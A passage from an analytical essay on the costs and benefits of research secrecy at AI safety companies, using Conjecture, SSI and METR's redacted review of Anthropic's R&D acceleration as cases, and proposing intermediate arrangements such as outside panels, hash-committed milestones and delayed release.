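Doubling any of the three inputs doubles the benefit, so the result depends mostly on the most uncertain one, which here is probably *p*. An idea that looks good on a small network may do nothing for a large one, and before any experiment, a reasonable estimate of *p* could be anywhere from 0.1% to 50%. Over that range, the benefit runs from 2 to 1,000 researcher-days. The company can test whether the idea works, but it can't do much to measure the harm, which is also very uncertain.

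Suppose one idea in ten passes a two-week test on a small model. An idea that passes has a 41% chance of working at full scale, and one that fails has a 1% chance, so the average is still the original 5%. Without a test, publishing every such idea does 100 researcher-days of expected harm per idea, and withholding every one loses 140. If the company tests first and withholds only the ideas that pass, the average loss falls to 32 researcher-days (0.1 × 140 + 0.9 × 20, where 20 is the expected harm from publishing an idea that failed). The test takes one researcher ten days, far less than the 68 it saves compared with publishing everything.

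Checking the literature takes even less effort. Beren described supposedly hazardous ideas that turned out to have been in print for years, so *u* was zero for them and keeping them secret protected nothing.

Valuing research time more highly doesn't strengthen the case for secrecy, because it raises the losses from secrecy as much as the benefit. Somebody who expects AGI to be catastrophic may still find 10,000 researcher-days an absurdly small harm, but the balance changes only if early AGI also does some other kind of harm, such as leaving governments less time to agree on limits. If that harm is three times as large as the lost research, the benefit of secrecy rises from 100 to 400 and the company should keep the secret. Leahy, who ended up campaigning for such limits, therefore had more reason for secrecy than somebody who was counting on research alone.

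CoEm was a whole programme rather than one finding, and missing out on criticism wastes more work when more people may be on the wrong track. Twenty people working for three years put in about 13,000 researcher-days. If open discussion had a 10% chance of showing at the start that the plan would fail, the expected loss from secrecy was about 1,300 researcher-days, more than 30 times the figure in the table. Hiding the method could still have been right if a leaked CoEm was as dangerous as Leahy believed.

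Secrecy can also earn money. If training is cheaper without those attention heads, a company that sells AI has both a commercial and a safety reason to keep that secret, and outsiders can't tell which one it acted on.

### What changes in a small company

In a small company, few people can check a secret project. Suppose each reader independently has a 10% chance of noticing a particular mistake. The chance that at least one reader catches it is 41% with five readers and 96% with 30. A company with thousands of employees can assign 30 people to a secret project and still hide it from nearly everyone else. Conjecture had about 22 employees in mid-2023, so it could not have found 30 readers even if it had told all of them.

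The one person who knows about every project is also likely to be busy. While Leahy was away talking to governments, nobody else could have noticed that two secret projects were solving the same problem.

A finding that the company will neither publish nor sell is worth nothing to an investor who wants a return. Conjecture's founders kept voting control, so investors could not order them to change course, but they could decline to invest more. A large company can pay for secret safety work out of its other revenue, while Conjecture had a transcription tool and, later, a programming platform in alpha testing.

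Small companies also tend not to last. One with a 20% chance of closing each year has a 41% chance of surviving for four years, so it would probably close before it could keep a promise to publish a secret result in four years. Conjecture announced its end about a month before its fourth anniversary.

A company that shows nobody its results has to rely on its reputation. In 2023 Conjecture had a year of public research that it had itself judged mostly weak.

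### Safe Superintelligence

A company with a famous founder can raise money while disclosing little about its work. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, left in May 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence (SSI) a month later with Daniel Levy and Daniel Gross, who had also invested in Conjecture. According to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), a Chinese news article from late August, SSI published no research over the next two years, and for a long time its website had little more than a short mission statement and a jobs page. It still raised $2 billion in 2025 at a $32 billion valuation, with no product or revenue.

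In July 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reported that the chipmaker Nvidia had also taken a substantial stake in SSI, which SSI said would let it increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months. SSI had raised $7 billion in total by late August, according to *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (Globes, 2026). That is about 700 times what Conjecture raised in 2022.

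At that point SSI had still not released a model, though it seemed close. The investor Gavin Baker had said on a podcast that SSI planned to release its first model in August. On 25 August Martin Casado, a partner at SSI investor a16z, a venture capital firm, said he had access to an unnamed model that would be the most important release of the year. 机器之心 reported rumours that the model was SSI's.

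The public had no better way to judge SSI's research than Conjecture's. But Sutskever had helped create AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, and had led work on OpenAI's GPT models. That record is good evidence that he can build powerful AI, but much weaker evidence that he can make it safe.

### Why Conjecture did not build a CoEm

SSI's fundraising suggests that secrecy alone doesn't make a company fail, but it may do more harm to a company without a famous founder. At least four other explanations could account for what happened to Conjecture, and several could be true together.

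| Explanation | Public evidence for it | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Outsiders could not examine the method in 2023 | Internal records of secret projects that repeated published work or contained mistakes an outsider would have caught |
| Inexperience | Conjecture's low opinion of its own 2022 research | A more experienced team getting further with the same plan |
| Difficulty of the agenda | No published way to calculate a bound, in 2023 or 2024 | A well-funded team getting stuck at the same point |
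| Lack of money | Conjecture could not afford to train its "empty" language model | Another company running that experiment |
| Speed of end-to-end systems | The roadmap relied on other companies' general models | Figures showing whether programmers left tactics.dev as those models improved |

The timing suggests that secrecy was not the main cause. Conjecture's 2022 research was public, and the company still considered most of it weak. It also published its roadmap 15 months before it announced its end, and no public CoEm followed. But many of its interpretability researchers had left by the time the roadmap came out, so it may have been too late to show what openness could have done.

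Secrecy also did not prevent all criticism. Readers found serious gaps in the plan from one short public post. Conjecture left most of their questions unanswered, so it would have lost the benefit of that criticism even under a more open policy.

Inexperience probably explains some of the poor early work, including the wrong penalty in the sparse autoencoder report. It is a less convincing explanation for CoEm. Two of the three people who wrote that report later published interpretability research at Apollo Research, and other groups adopted their method. They could evidently do useful research on a different problem, although that is little evidence about the staff who stayed to build CoEm.

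Money is harder to assess. If each of 22 employees cost $200,000 a year, $10 million would have lasted a little over two years with nothing spent on computing power. Conjecture lasted longer than that, so it must have raised or earned more, or spent less. A shortage of money can also result from other problems, since investors may turn down a company if its research looks too hard or if they can't see the research.

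Conjecture may have failed to finish CoEm because other systems advanced too quickly or because the agenda was too hard. A worldwide pause in 2023 could, in principle, have shown which, since it would have given the company enough time only if speed was the problem. According to a former intern's account, the company's strategy assumed international rules of that kind, but governments never adopted them, so the plan was never tried under the conditions it was designed for.

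Difficulty still seems the strongest of the five explanations. Neither of Conjecture's public plans explained how to show that a system made of understood parts is bounded. More money or slower rivals would have given the company more time to work on this problem but would not have made it easier. This judgement rests on public documents, and Conjecture's unpublished finetuning results could change it.

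A simpler possibility is that the company could have continued but Leahy thought campaigning was more urgent. Accounts that showed plenty of money left in March 2026 would support this.

### Between open and closed

A company can reduce the costs of secrecy without publishing its methods. Five arrangements differ mainly in who sees the work and when.

| Arrangement | Who sees the methods | What everyone else learns | Main weakness |
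|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted panel | A few outside researchers | The panel's verdict, if the company lets it publish one | Qualified reviewers are scarce and busy |
| Review by funders | The funder's experts | Whether the funder paid | The funder has aims of its own |
| Milestones without methods | Nobody outside | Whether the company meets its targets | The company chooses the targets |
| Delayed release | Everyone, after a fixed time | Everything, but late | The company may close first |
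| Release on closure | Everyone, or a chosen custodian | What the company learned | Few people are left to prepare it |

#### Outside evaluators

The June 2023 critics had suggested a small panel for CoEm. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a much larger version of that idea. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for just over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. It saw benchmark scores for internal models, data on training and the company's forecasts for a future model, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating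 Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Its main public evidence was a set of benchmark scores that were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

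METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for them from the published assessment. Anthropic said it did this because the confidential details might help other AI developers move faster. Conjecture gave much the same reason for its secrecy, and in both cases the information would also be useful to commercial rivals. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had openly listed commercial sensitivity among the reasons for not publishing everything.

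Readers therefore have to take part of METR's conclusion on trust, but they know which part. The agreement let METR disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but accepted them in exchange for the assessment, and suggested that Congress should demand the full version.

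The arrangement also let METR correct the company in public. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report stated that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, giving a central estimate just below two and calling a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the company might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

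Conjecture would have struggled to get a review like this. METR's work took about 28 person-weeks, which is easier to justify for a leading AI developer than for a company of 22 people with no finished system. METR could also compare Anthropic's recent benchmark scores with earlier ones, but CoEm had no scores to compare.

A small company could still copy the terms on a smaller scale. Two outside researchers might spend a week each on a secret project and then publish a one-page verdict, noting what they had to leave out. In the worked example, the company loses 40 researcher-days for lack of criticism, so a ten-day review breaks even if it recovers a quarter of that. Anthropic requires its evaluators to hold no equity in the company they are evaluating. A small company could adopt that rule too, but alignment is a small field, so many qualified reviewers will be friends or competitors of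 the people they review.

#### Funders and milestones

Conjecture discussed its plans confidentially with funders in 2022, before it announced CoEm. SSI did something similar with Nvidia. 余 (2026), in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*, reported that SSI gave Nvidia rare access to its secret research before Nvidia invested $5 billion.

An investment of that size is evidence of the quality of SSI's research, but weaker evidence than it seems. SSI had mainly used Google's chips, and the deal moved it to Nvidia's, so Nvidia had a reason to invest even if the research was only fairly good. Suppose there was an 80% chance that Nvidia would invest if the research was excellent and a 40% chance if it was not. An outsider who had put the chance of excellent research at 30% should then raise it to 46%. The investment is even weaker evidence about safety, which Nvidia may not have been checking.

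Telling funders can also be risky. Conjecture warned its staff to be especially careful around capabilities engineers and people with executive power, and if the funder is a chipmaker, its review team is likely to include both.

Publishing milestones avoids showing the work to anyone. If even the target is sensitive, the company can commit to it without revealing it:

1. It writes down a dated prediction, such as "this module will make fewer than 20 mistakes in 1,000 cases by June", and adds a long string of random characters.
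2. It runs the file through a standard program that produces a short code called a hash, and publishes the code.
3. In June it releases the file. Anyone can run the same program and check that the code matches, which shows that the company has not changed the prediction.

The random characters stop a rival from finding the prediction by guessing likely sentences and comparing their hashes. A dishonest company could publish hashes of 20 predictions and reveal only the one that came true, so a company using this method should number its predictions and promise to reveal them all. Outsiders would then learn how well the company predicts its own results, though not whether its targets were worth meeting.

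#### Later release

Delayed release makes sense because *u* falls with time. In the worked example, there is an 80% chance that somebody else finds the idea within two years. If a rival publishes it, the company can see that the secret no longer protects anything, but if the rival keeps quiet, the company can't tell and continues to bear the drawbacks of secrecy. A fixed release date limits the loss in both cases.

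The members of a project could vote to postpone its release date if the finding still looked dangerous. This would reverse Conjecture's default, because secrecy would end unless the members voted to extend it. If ten members each have a 90% chance of favouring release, and an extension takes a majority, the project will almost always come out on schedule. Release may then be too easy for a very dangerous finding, so the company could let a smaller group, such as three of the ten, postpone it once.

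A company that plans to release its work when it closes has to prepare while it still has staff. For example, each project leader could write a two-page summary every quarter, separating what is safe to publish from what is not, and leave a copy with a law firm or another safety group. Conjecture already planned to have project leaders check their access documents quarterly, so this would have added little work. But whoever holds the copy might leak it. A commenter on Conjecture's policy similarly warned that even a file of approved public statements would be highly sensitive.

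A secret can also be most at risk when a company closes. If the company has debts, whoever winds it up normally has to sell its assets to repay the creditors. A cheaper way to train AI could be its most valuable asset, and the most likely buyer is another AI developer. Conjecture's policy named successors for the coordinator but had no rule for the company's closure. Founders who want to prevent such a sale have to act long before the money runs out, for instance by having a separate nonprofit own the research from the start.
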